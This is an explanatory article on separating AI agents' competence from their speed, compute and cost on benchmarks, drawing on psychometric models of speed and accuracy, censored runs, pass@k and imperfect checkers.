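# Measuring AI agents' competence separately from their speed and cost

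## What an agent's benchmark score mixes together

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, until it submits an answer or is stopped. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the results, and they usually publish a single figure for each agent, the percentage of tasks it got right. That percentage depends on the agent's competence, but also on how long the evaluators let it work, how many tries they allowed and how much computing they paid for. Psychologists who design tests for people have dealt with a similar problem for about a century, because a mark in a timed exam reflects both knowledge and pace. Their statistical models may help separate an agent's competence from the resources it uses.

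### From runs to a success rate

A language model alone only produces text from text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent, in which the model reads the current state, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software that runs this loop is the scaffold, which many writers call a harness. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the output and manages what stays in the model's context as the record grows. An agent evaluation therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model in a new scaffold is a different agent and may well get a different score.

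A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop, which a grader then marks. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tasks are reported problems in open-source Python projects, and the grader runs each project's own tests on the agent's repair. Evaluators give the agent every task one or more times, calculate the share of successful runs on each task, and average those shares. An agent that solves one task in five out of five runs and another in one out of five scores 60% on the pair. Repetition matters because an agent's results vary from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues tried 432 configurations of a coding agent on each of four scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

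Runs also need a limit, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise continue indefinitely. Evaluators set this limit, called the budget, in minutes, steps, dollars or tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes.) Wiedmann and colleagues allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a double budget of ten hours and 5 million tokens, in which an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token that the provider has already stored counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. Agents there could check their remaining budget at any time. The security agents in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) had a dollar cap that they did not know about. An agent that knows its deadline can hurry, so its score partly measures how well it paces itself.

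### Competence, time, computing and money

Competence is the agent's ability to find a correct solution, which means knowing what to try, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. Wall-clock time is the time from when the agent starts to when it stops. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works, as opposed to during training, and evaluators mostly measure it in tokens. Monetary cost is the amount charged for the agent's work. People often use one of these as a proxy for another, which can mislead because they don't always rise and fall together.

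Prices show that an agent's speed and cost can change while its competence stays the same. Anthropic's customer documentation page *Fast mode* describes a higher-priced option that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in capability. On OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of late 2026, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $24 for eligible background work that can wait eight hours, and $120 on the fastest service. The model and token count are the same at all three rates, so a customer who chooses the fastest service over the background rate pays five times as much to get an answer of the same quality sooner.

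Token counts are an awkward measure too, because a large model does more computing per token than a small one, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls token counts incomparable across models or providers and recommends reporting dollars, along with the price schedule. Using more tokens also doesn't always take more time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, and varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. When they moved Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort, its output rose from 1,598 to 4,125 tokens per task, but its time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, it had kept repeating actions that did not work. Its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

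Some of the time that counts toward a benchmark's time limit has nothing to do with the agent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that software downloads, slow replies from the model's provider and retries after errors all use up time meant for solving the problem on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Two laboratories could therefore publish different scores for the same agent because one had a worse connection.

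### A slow agent and a fast one

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a slow agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and a fast agent solves 40%, with one run per task. Each of the slow agent's runs costs $4 and takes 40 minutes, whether or not it succeeds. The fast agent's runs cost $0.25 and take 4 minutes. A leaderboard that lists only success rates puts the slow agent 20 points ahead, and most readers would conclude that it is more competent.

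The higher-scoring agent may be more competent, but it also had sixteen times the money and ten times the time, and its 60% score doesn't show how it would have done with less. If the evaluators had stopped it at $0.25, it might have kept most of its lead or solved almost nothing. A reader who attributes the whole gap to competence may be crediting the agent with gains that came from its larger budget. The same mistake is easy to make with successive versions of one product. When a developer quadruples the limit on each run and the score goes up, the new version looks more competent.

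The opposite mistake is to underrate the fast agent because it had only one attempt. One slow run costs as much as sixteen fast ones. In the 40 minutes that the slow agent takes, the fast agent could make ten attempts one after another, or all sixteen side by side in four minutes. The extra attempts won't help if it fails the same 60% of tasks every time. If its failures are mostly bad luck, more attempts will produce more solutions, but a checker, such as a test suite, has to pick out the attempt that worked. In that case, with a good checker, the fast agent could score higher than the slow one and still cost less.

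Real agents differ widely in speed and cost, and a high price or a long run doesn't guarantee a better score. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash equalled the best score of all at $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Power tests and speeded tests

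Exam designers distinguish speed tests from power tests, a distinction the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen formalized in 1950. A pure speed test has items so easy that everyone would get them right and a time limit so tight that few people finish, so the score measures how fast someone works. A pure power test has items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the score is the number of right answers. Van der Linden (2009) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* that both are ideals and that every real test is a hybrid. Designers call a test speeded to the extent that scores depend on the rate of work as well as on correctness.

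Timed test scores reflect both how accurately people answer without a time limit and how quickly they finish, which Davidson and Carroll found in 1945 to be distinct factors when they measured completion time separately. Many psychologists had thought it harmless to mix the two, on the theory that quick people were also the able ones. Daniel Jurich, in *A History of Test Speededness*, describes a 1923 experiment in which Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people the US Army's Alpha test and had them write in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, and in red until they were done. Scores at the standard time correlated at 0.945 with the untimed scores, so the ranking hardly changed. Davidson and Carroll pointed out that the two scores were bound to correlate, because the untimed score included everything already written in black.

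Letting an agent continue past its budget and then correlating the scores from before and after has the same flaw. The purpose of the scores also differs. Early testers mainly wanted to rank people, and a ranking can stay the same under a harsh time limit that lowers everyone's marks. But someone who needs to know whether an agent can do a particular job at all can't learn that from a stable ranking.

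An agent benchmark with a capped budget combines the hard items of a power test with the time limit of a speeded one. The more often runs hit the cap, the more speeded the benchmark is. For paper exams, Stafford proposed in 1971 to measure speededness as the share of all errors that were questions the candidate never attempted. A rough equivalent for agents is the share of failed runs that ended because the budget ran out. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit on each, that was 518 of 660 unresolved runs, and the paper acknowledges that its rankings reflect time efficiency as well as problem-solving. The match is rough because exam candidates never started the questions being counted, whereas these agents had worked on the task for 90 minutes. Candidates can also skip a hard question to save time for the others, which an agent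 can't do when each task has its own limit.

### Runs that the budget cuts short

Statisticians call an observation right-censored when monitoring stops before the event happens, as when a medical study ends with some patients still alive. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, apply the idea to agents. Let *T* be the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task, and *C* the number at which the evaluators stop it. They observe only the smaller of the two, min(*T*, *C*), and whether the agent had succeeded by then. They therefore know *T* if the agent succeeded, but only that *T* > *C* if the run was censored. The agent might have been one step from finishing, or it might never have finished, in which case *T* is infinite. A run in which the agent submits a wrong answer before reaching the limit is a different kind of failure, because the agent ended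 the run itself.

Benchmarks handle censored runs in different ways. Terminal-Bench's graders mark whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs they grade pass, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). Wiedmann and colleagues give an unfinished run no score. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) labels a zero-score run "censored" if it used up its steps, and leaves it out of the estimates of capability. The choice can change a score substantially. If 40 of 100 runs pass, 30 end in a wrong answer and 30 hit the limit without producing an answer, counting the last group as failures gives 40%, while dropping it gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. With no limit, the score could be anything from 40% to 70%. The 40% is a fair estimate of the agent's success rate within that budget, but the 57% is a fair estimate for a larger budget only if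 the runs that hit the limit were otherwise like the rest. That is unlikely, because long runs tend to come from long and difficult tasks. Researchers who test people face the same decision. *How much power and speed is measured in this test?* (2013) imposes cut-offs on recorded response times and codes late answers either as failures or as missing.

Relaxing the limits that stop agents mid-task raises scores in some cases and barely changes them in others. On Terminal-Bench 2, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports gains of 5 to 10 percentage points from lifting the time and memory limits, mostly on a few tasks that agents repeatedly ran out of time on but solved reliably without the limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an anonymous "Model E" that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench,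 a set of cybersecurity problems, yet barely improved with a much larger token budget. A high share of runs stopped by a limit therefore doesn't establish whether the limit lowered the agent's score.

Caps also affect some agents more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* finds that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench run out of time more often than they give wrong answers. These include small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT 5.4 mini, so using a small model doesn't necessarily make an agent fast.

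### One number or a curve

An agent's competence could be a single number or a curve that gives a success rate for each budget. Van der Linden reports that in 1937 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a single number that doesn't depend on time, defining a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success given infinite time. This definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody can pay for an infinitely long test, and because with endless attempts and a perfect checker, even blind guessing would eventually solve some tasks.

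The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, prefers the curve. Its *More compute, more capability* treats a score from a capped test as a lower bound if the agent's success rate was still rising when the test stopped. In van der Linden's similar account of human test-takers, ability depends on the speed at which a person chooses to work, and scores rank people by ability only if they all work at the same speed.

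A single number can rank two agents correctly for everybody only if their curves don't cross, so that one agent is ahead at every budget. If the fast agent leads at $0.25 and the slow agent leads at $4, the ranking depends on the budget. Psychometric models offer a compromise, with one number for ability and another for speed, but how much of a real agent's curve those two numbers can describe is an empirical question.

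Buyers need to know how much of a score comes from the agent's budget, because they pay for that budget as well as the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while the small model o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The extra three points may be worth the money to a firm whose failures are expensive, but not to one that can simply try again. A Pareto frontier helps buyers compare agents by leaving out any agent that another matches or beats on both price and accuracy and beats on at least one, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining agents a buyer should choose. Researchers want to know whether a higher score came from a better model, a better scaffold, or only a larger budget.

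Safety evaluators risk missing a dangerous ability altogether. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) liken the usual test, with a modest budget and one chance to answer, to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They want results at large budgets, to show what a well-funded group could achieve, and at small ones, to show what almost anyone could. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. The price of 30 million tokens keeps falling, so an attack that only a rich organization can afford this year may soon be affordable for many people.

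## How psychometricians model speed and accuracy together

Psychometricians usually give a person separate numbers for ability and speed by using the model in van der Linden's *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2007). It combines a model of which questions people answer correctly with a model of how long they take. The ability it estimates is the person's ability at the speed they happened to work, and the same restriction applies when the model is used for agents.

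### Ability, difficulty and the response curve

A percentage mark depends on the questions as well as on the person. Someone who gets 70% on an easy test may know less than someone who gets 50% on a hard one. Item response theory, the standard statistical method behind large exams, gets round this by estimating the qualities of the people and the questions together. Psychometricians call each question an item. They give each person an ability, written θ, and each item a difficulty, written *b*, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

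P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and the chance of a right answer is 50%. Plotted against ability, that chance traces an S-shaped response curve, from close to zero for the least able people to close to 100% for the most able. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises at the 50% point. If *a* is 1, a person one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and a person one unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 2, those chances become 88% and 12%, so the item distinguishes the two people better. On multiple-choice tests, psychometricians often add a guessing parameter that keeps the curve from falling to zero. With four options, it might be about 25%.

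Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer looks for the values that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose a person faces three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and gets only the last one wrong. For a person of ability 0, the probability of those answers is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 27%. It is 32% for ability 1 and 23% for ability 2. The best-fitting value is about 0.8, though an estimate from only three items is quite uncertain and more items would make it more precise.

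Multiplying the three chances is valid only if, for a person of given ability, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right, a condition psychometricians call local independence. The ability scale has no zero or unit of its own, so by convention the average person in the sample has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. An ability of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the people tested, not an absolute amount of competence.

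### A model for response times

None of this uses the time people take. Two candidates with identical answers get the same ability estimate even if one finished in half the time, and van der Linden asks why anyone should count those performances as equal. By 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch had modelled both accuracy and speed, with one model for the number of words a child misreads and another for reading speed. Rasch doubted that slow readers generally make more mistakes, and left the question to later research.

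Speed on a test item is the amount of work the item requires divided by the time taken, just as a car's speed is distance divided by time. In van der Linden's example, one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may well have worked faster, because the item required more work. The amount of work in an item is unknown, so the model estimates it from the data, as it does difficulty. Van der Linden calls this amount the item's time intensity. The two sums differ in time intensity but hardly at all in difficulty, since anyone who can add three-digit numbers can add two-digit ones.

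Response times can't go below zero but can run very long, so their distribution is lopsided. Taking logarithms makes it more symmetrical and turns the division into a subtraction:

log time = time intensity − speed + noise

The noise follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so this is a lognormal model of the times themselves. The average person has a speed of 0. If that person's median time on an item is 60 seconds, the item's time intensity is the natural logarithm of 60, or 4.09. A person who works twice as fast has a speed of log 2, or 0.69, so their expected log time is 4.09 − 0.69 = 3.40, and their median time is 30 seconds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of this person's times on such items will fall between 18 and 49 seconds. On an item where the average person's median is three minutes, the faster person's median would be 90 seconds. Under this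 model, a faster person saves the same proportion of time on every item, apart from noise.

### Connecting the two models

So far, the abilities and difficulties in one model are unconnected to the speeds and time intensities in the other. Van der Linden connects them at a second level, which describes how these quantities vary together across people and across items. Each person's ability and speed come as a pair from a two-dimensional bell curve, with a correlation to be estimated. The items' parameters have their own joint distribution, which can capture a tendency for difficult items to take longer.

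Because ability and speed are correlated, response times provide some information about ability. If the correlation is 0.3, a person whose speed is one standard deviation above average has an expected ability 0.3 standard deviations above average, before considering their answers. This information is weak, since it leaves 91% of the variance in ability unexplained. Response times help most on a short test, where the answers alone leave ability uncertain. But using them means two people with the same answers can receive different ability estimates because one was faster, which would be awkward in a public ranking.

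Estimates of the correlation between ability and speed vary widely across the studies that van der Linden reviews. The correlation was 0.30 on a US accountancy exam, 0.25 on a test of Dutch as a foreign language and 0.04 on an arithmetic test for military recruits. It was −0.25 on the quantitative section of the GMAT, the business school admission test, and −0.65 on a test of knowledge of the natural world. Van der Linden's explanation is that able people manage their time better, speeding up to finish when the limit is tight and using spare time when they have it. If so, the correlation partly reflects the conditions of the test and may not hold on another test.

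Raw times would be a poor substitute for the speeds the model estimates. On the recruits' arithmetic test, ability and speed were almost unrelated, but the more able people still spent longer because the test was adaptive. It gave harder items to people who were doing well, and those items took more time. Van der Linden also compares two unconnected students on the same 15 items. Each student's right and wrong answers correlate with the other's response times, at 0.27 and 0.21, because the items vary in both difficulty and length.

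### One person at two speeds

People taking a test settle on a pace that suits their working style, their understanding of the instructions and their sense of the time limit. Van der Linden calls this pace their effective speed, and the accuracy that goes with it their effective ability. If they had worked faster, their effective ability would probably have been lower. Psychologists call this within-person relationship the speed–accuracy trade-off.

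Ana, a made-up test taker, answers a set of items with a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a median time of 60 seconds. Ana chooses to work at 30 seconds per item and gets 62% right, which corresponds to an ability of 0.5. When an examiner makes Ana slow down to 60 seconds per item, the share rises to 79%, which corresponds to an ability of 1.3. Ana has learned nothing in between, and each estimate is correct for its own speed. The table adds a second person, Ben, who prefers to take 60 seconds per item.

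| | At 30 seconds per item | At 60 seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | ability 0.5 (62% right) | ability 1.3 (79% right) |
| Ben | ability 0.0 (50% right) | ability 0.8 (69% right) |

In an ordinary sitting, Ana chooses the faster pace and Ben the slower one. The hierarchical model would correctly estimate that Ana is faster, but it would give Ben the higher ability, 0.8 against 0.5, even though Ana is better than Ben at either pace. An ordinary sitting fills in only one cell of each person's row, and adding items makes that cell more precise without filling in the other.

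The correlation between ability and speed across people can't fill in the missing cells, because it compares different people. Suppose most of the fast workers on this test resemble a third person, Clara, who has an ability of 1.5 at 30 seconds per item. Faster people would then tend to be more accurate, and the correlation would be positive, but Clara, Ana and Ben would each still lose accuracy by hurrying. Van der Linden states that the only way to demonstrate the trade-off is to force a test taker to work faster or slower and see how their success rate changes.

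If a benchmark runs each agent at a single effort setting, a model fitted to the results can estimate how able each agent is at that setting and how much time or computing it uses there. The model can't predict how well the agent would do with four times the budget. Finding that agents that spend more also score higher wouldn't help, because those agents differ in other ways, such as the quality of their training.

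Some earlier psychometricians tried to build the trade-off into the response curve. Edward Roskam's 1987 model adds the logarithm of the time spent to a person's ability. Doubling the time then doubles the odds of success for everyone on every item, raising a 50% chance to 67%, and with unlimited time anyone could solve anything. In a later model by Wang and Hanson, success levels off at the ordinary response curve as time increases, which seems more realistic for difficult problems. Van der Linden objects that both models describe how one person's accuracy changes with time but are fitted to data from many people who each worked at one speed. If each person keeps a steady pace, the data contain no trade-off to model, and one ability and one speed per person are enough.

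That defence depends on candidates keeping a steady pace. The accountancy exam allowed a check because candidates saw the items in random order, so any drift in pace would show up as a difference in response times between positions. They were slower at the start, by 1.3 seconds at most on items that took about a minute. These candidates were well-prepared adults with a strong reason to concentrate. People taking a test that doesn't count may keep a less steady pace.

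### Setting the speed by experiment

Goldhammer (2015), in *Measuring ability, speed, or both*, proposed that the examiner set the pace instead of estimating each person's speed afterwards. If everyone worked at the same pace, differences in accuracy would no longer include differences in how people balance speed against care. A time limit on the whole test won't achieve this, because candidates can still divide their time among the items as they please, but a limit on each item comes closer.

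Goldhammer and colleagues (2021) used such limits to test the component skills of reading, where efficiency matters because slow word recognition uses up attention that a reader needs to understand the text. They argue that ability or speed alone could mislead as a measure of efficiency, since a person can raise one by giving up some of the other. They therefore define efficiency as ability at a given speed, and set that speed with a time limit on each item. This resembles measuring an agent's success rate at a particular budget, which is one point on its capability curve.

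A published reply to Goldhammer's proposal, *Can response speed be fixed, and does this lead to unconfounded measurement*, supports changing test conditions to suit the purpose of the measurement, but raises the two doubts in its title. Both seem reasonable. A time limit only sets a maximum, so someone who answers after 10 of the 30 seconds has still chosen their own speed. Experimental psychologists sometimes avoid this by requiring an answer when a signal sounds. That works for recognizing a word, but in a long calculation it would mostly interrupt people halfway through. The second doubt is harder to remove. Even if everyone takes exactly 30 seconds, their ranking might be different at 60, and an examiner who wants to know whether it is has to test at both.

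Testing the same people at more than one speed is less common, but it is possible even when the stakes are high. In *Assessing the speed–accuracy tradeoff in psychological testing using experimental manipulations*, Alfers, Gittler and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions within a high-stakes test of spatial ability to measure the same candidates at different speeds. Instructions control speed less strictly than deadlines and may affect some candidates more than others, so the experimenter still needs to record how much each person's pace changed.

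### When time and accuracy stay linked

The hierarchical model also relies on an assumption called conditional independence. Once a person's ability and speed are known, along with the item's difficulty and time intensity, an unexpectedly slow answer should be no more or less likely to be right than an unexpectedly fast one. In symbols, the joint probability of an answer *u* and a time *t* splits into two separate factors:

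f(u, t | θ, τ) = f(u | θ) × f(t | τ)

Here τ is the person's speed. Without this split, the two models couldn't be fitted side by side as if each were complete. The framework similarly assumes that answers to different items are independent given ability, and that times on different items are independent given speed.

In *Statistical Tests of Conditional Independence Between Responses and/or Response Times*, van der Linden and Glas (2010) tested all three independence assumptions on a computerized exam with 1,104 candidates and 96 items. To test independence between answers and times, they gave each item a parameter that lets right answers take more or less time than wrong ones from people of the same speed, then tested whether it was zero. At the 5% level, about five items should fail by chance, but 56 failed. The test for independence between the times on pairs of items produced 63 failures,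 and the test for independence between answers produced 17.

They nevertheless regarded the model as sound because the effects were tiny. Times for right and wrong answers typically differed by 0.47 seconds, when the average response took 75 seconds. With over a thousand candidates, a statistical test can detect discrepancies too small to matter in practice. The 63 failures between response times came from tests with only 24 to 79 people each, so sample size doesn't explain them, but the average leftover correlation there was also just 0.06. The links between answers were more worrying. A typical one would shift an average candidate's chance of success from 53% to 57%, and one item had an effect more than five times as large.

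Other tests have shown more substantial patterns. *Modelling Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* analyzed a low-stakes educational test and found that slower answers were more likely to be right on difficult items and more likely to be wrong on easy ones. This is plausible, because persistence helps with hard problems, and a person who is slow on an easy one is probably confused. For many items, slow answers also revealed less about ability. *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* cites violations of conditional independence in several other data sets, so the data from the accountancy candidates may have fit that assumption unusually well.

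*Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) describes how such links arise. A candidate who becomes less careful towards the end of a test gives faster and worse answers. One who gets tired gives slower and worse answers, which reverses the link between time and accuracy. A student who skipped a chapter will find items on that chapter unusually hard and slow to answer. People also solve the same item by methods that differ in speed and reliability, such as a mental shortcut or written column subtraction for 1400 − 797. Random guesses are fast and mostly wrong, but on an item with a very tempting wrong option, weak students might do better by guessing than by thinking.

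The proposed fixes mostly describe the leftover link between accuracy and time without explaining it. One lets the unexplained parts of accuracy and time correlate. *Modelling Conditional Dependence* lets an item's easiness and discrimination change according to whether the answer was slow or fast for that person on that item. A third approach sorts individual answers into hidden classes, such as fast and slow solutions, with a separate response curve for each. Bolsinova and colleagues warn that times and answers alone may not be enough to identify the cause, because several causes produce the same pattern. They suggest adding outside information, such as the item's position in the test, eye movements, or people's own accounts of how they solved a problem.

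### Gathering evidence until it is enough

The diffusion model starts from a theory of how people decide. Experimental psychologists developed it for quick choices between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. It treats a decision as a noisy process in which evidence accumulates over time. The evidence drifts towards the right answer on average but fluctuates, and the person responds when it reaches the boundary for either option. They make an error when it reaches the wrong boundary first.

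In the diffusion model, the drift rate is the average speed at which useful evidence builds up, and reflects how capable the person is and how easy the item is. The distance between the boundaries reflects caution, because a careful person waits for more evidence before answering. Changing the boundaries therefore produces a speed–accuracy trade-off without any change in capability.

Higher accuracy with much slower responses points to more caution, while the same improvement without any slowing points to a higher rate of information gain. For example, with a drift rate of 1 and boundaries 1 unit apart, in units that make the noise equal to 1, a person who starts halfway between the boundaries is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. Doubling the distance between the boundaries raises accuracy to 88%, but the decision then takes 0.76 units, more than three times as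 long. Doubling the drift rate instead also raises accuracy to 88%, and the time falls to 0.19 units.

This looks like the separation that evaluators of agents want, and the model is also connected to item response theory. Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models*, analyse a version in which the chance of a right answer follows the same S-shaped response curve. But the model achieves this separation by assuming that people decide through a particular process. If they don't, its estimates of drift and caution may be precise but wrong.

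The diffusion model is a doubtful fit for complex problems, and so for most agent benchmarks. *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much, Mutak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant drift means evidence keeps accumulating indefinitely, whereas someone working on a test item eventually runs out of knowledge and ideas. The standard model also requires a choice between two answers and is difficult to extend to open questions. Coding tasks and research problems are open questions, and a solver can run out of ideas on them.

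Much and colleagues propose a replacement in which information rises quickly at first and then levels off:

I(t) = μ(1 − exp(−αt))

The ceiling μ is the most the person could ever work out about the item, and α sets how quickly they approach it. The person solves the item if their information reaches a threshold, and gives up if progress becomes too slow before that. In one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold is 10 and the person's ceiling is 10.4. They would have solved the item after about 8 units of time, but their progress slows so much that they stop between 5 and 6. Another person, with a ceiling of 9, could never solve the item and stops at about 5. Both end with a wrong answer after nearly the same time, though only the second lacked the ability to solve the item. When an agent stops early, evaluators likewise can't tell from its wrong answer and the time it took whether it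 could have solved the task.

The model fits answers and times on single items well in two data sets. So far it handles each item separately, so it doesn't yet estimate a person's ability across a whole test. Competing models treat giving up as a race, which the person loses if their patience runs out before they reach the solution. Much and colleagues object that patience in these models runs out regardless of progress, whereas real people rarely stop while they are making progress.

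### Scoring speed and accuracy in a single mark

An examiner can also tell candidates in advance how speed will count. Gunter Maris and Han van der Maas proposed a rule in 2012 for tests with a time limit on each item. A right answer earns the time remaining, and a wrong answer loses it. If *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *d* is the limit and *t* is the time taken, the score on an item is:

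(2x − 1)(d − t)

With a 60-second limit, a right answer after 20 seconds earns 40 points and a wrong one loses 40. After 55 seconds, the gain or loss is only 5 points. A candidate who guesses at once among four options loses 30 points on average, because they gain 60 a quarter of the time and lose 60 the rest of the time. Waiting until the limit scores zero. The rule discourages wild guessing while rewarding people who know the answer quickly. Because every candidate knows the rule, those who want a high score have a reason to balance speed and accuracy in the same way, whereas an ordinary test leaves that balance to each candidate's preference.

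Maris and van der Maas also derived a statistical model from this rule, the signed residual time model. Unlike the hierarchical model, it has one quantity for each person. Marsman and colleagues note that it doesn't assume conditional independence. In the model, able people's fast answers are more likely to be right than their slow ones. The chance of a right answer, averaged over all response times, again follows an S-shaped curve, with the time limit in the role of discrimination. The model also implies that an answer given just as time runs out is equally likely to be right or wrong, whatever the person's ability. That may be tolerable for mental arithmetic, but it poorly describes difficult work, in which good solutions often come late.

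The rule is designed to combine speed and competence, using a fixed exchange rate between seconds and correct answers. The inverse efficiency score, which divides average response time by the share of correct answers, also fixes an exchange rate. The right rate depends on what the score is for. A test of multiplication fluency can reasonably reward every second saved, but in a medical diagnosis a few minutes usually matter much less than an error.

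### What the data must contain

Estimating ability and speed separately requires the outcome and time of every answer, and different people must have attempted the same items. The expected time depends only on the difference between an item's time intensity and a person's speed, so if Ana had answered only arithmetic items and Ben only reading items, nobody could tell whether Ana was fast or the arithmetic items were quick to answer. The recorded time must also reflect the person's work on the item, not something else such as a delay in loading the page.

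Most attempts must end before the time limit. The 2005 report version of van der Linden's framework describes tests with generous limits that people normally finish. Treating a censored time (one cut off by the limit) as complete makes slow people look faster than they are and long items look shorter. Analysts can extend the lognormal model to handle censoring, but if the limit cuts off most of the difficult attempts, the results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the time distribution beyond the limit.

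Estimating the correlation between ability and speed also requires a large number of people. If the correlation in a sample is 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.35 with 1,104 people, but from −0.16 to 0.66 with 20. Both intervals would be wider after allowing for errors in the ability and speed estimates. Twenty agents would be a respectable number for a benchmark, but too few to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative in this example. Analysts also need to check that each person kept a roughly constant pace, and that any remaining association between time and accuracy is small enough to ignore.

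Psychometricians can use a data set that meets all these conditions to estimate each person's ability at the speed they chose. To find out how competent the same person would be at another speed, they have to assign at least two speeds and record the results at each, preferably in random order so that practice and fatigue don't favour one of them. Two speeds are enough to show whether accuracy changes, but finding where it levels off takes several. Testing people repeatedly is expensive, and they may remember items they have already seen, which is why van der Linden considers repeated testing on the same item a poor way to check the model's assumptions. Evaluators can give an agent the same task repeatedly, with a different budget and no memory of earlier attempts each time.

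## The arithmetic of retries, cost per success and Pareto frontiers

Each new run of an agent on a task is another chance to solve it, so knowing the agent's success rate and the price of a run might be enough to calculate what a larger budget would buy. In the earlier hypothetical example, the slow agent solves 60% of tasks at $4 and 40 minutes per run, and the fast one solves 40% at $0.25 and 4 minutes.

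### What extra attempts add

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the fast agent has a 40% chance on every task and a perfect checker picks out the attempt that worked, three attempts solve 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of tasks for at most $0.75 per task. That beats the slow agent's 60% at less than a fifth of the price.

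But the formula applies to one task at a time, and 40% is an average over a whole benchmark. The fast agent might instead have an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average would still be 40%, but three attempts per task would solve 99.2% of the first half and none of the second, or 49.6% overall. No number of attempts would take it past 50%, so it could never catch the slow agent. For a given average, unequal difficulty always lowers pass@k, because repeated attempts at easy tasks soon add little.

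Real benchmarks look more like the second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. The formula predicts 96% success after ten attempts, but the model reached only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the problems. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding a different model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Mixing in Gemma-7B added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected under independence.

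Evaluators can avoid the error by calculating pass@k for each task separately and then averaging. For each task, pass@k is the share of possible sets of *k* runs that include at least one success. If four of ten runs succeed, 100 of the 120 possible sets of three contain a success, so pass@3 is 83% on that task. But ten runs can't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent solves once in a thousand attempts. An agent can also reach a high pass@k through many attempts without being what most people would call competent. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of problems at least once when allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each.

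### When the checker makes mistakes

A user can submit only one answer, so a person or a program has to choose it. One option is to take the most common answer, but the accuracy of this method levelled off at about 43% on the same MATH problems. Most coding agents can check their work against tests, but some wrong programs pass.

Let *t* be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, Iyengar's formula gives its chance of submitting a right one within *k* attempts:

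P(right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

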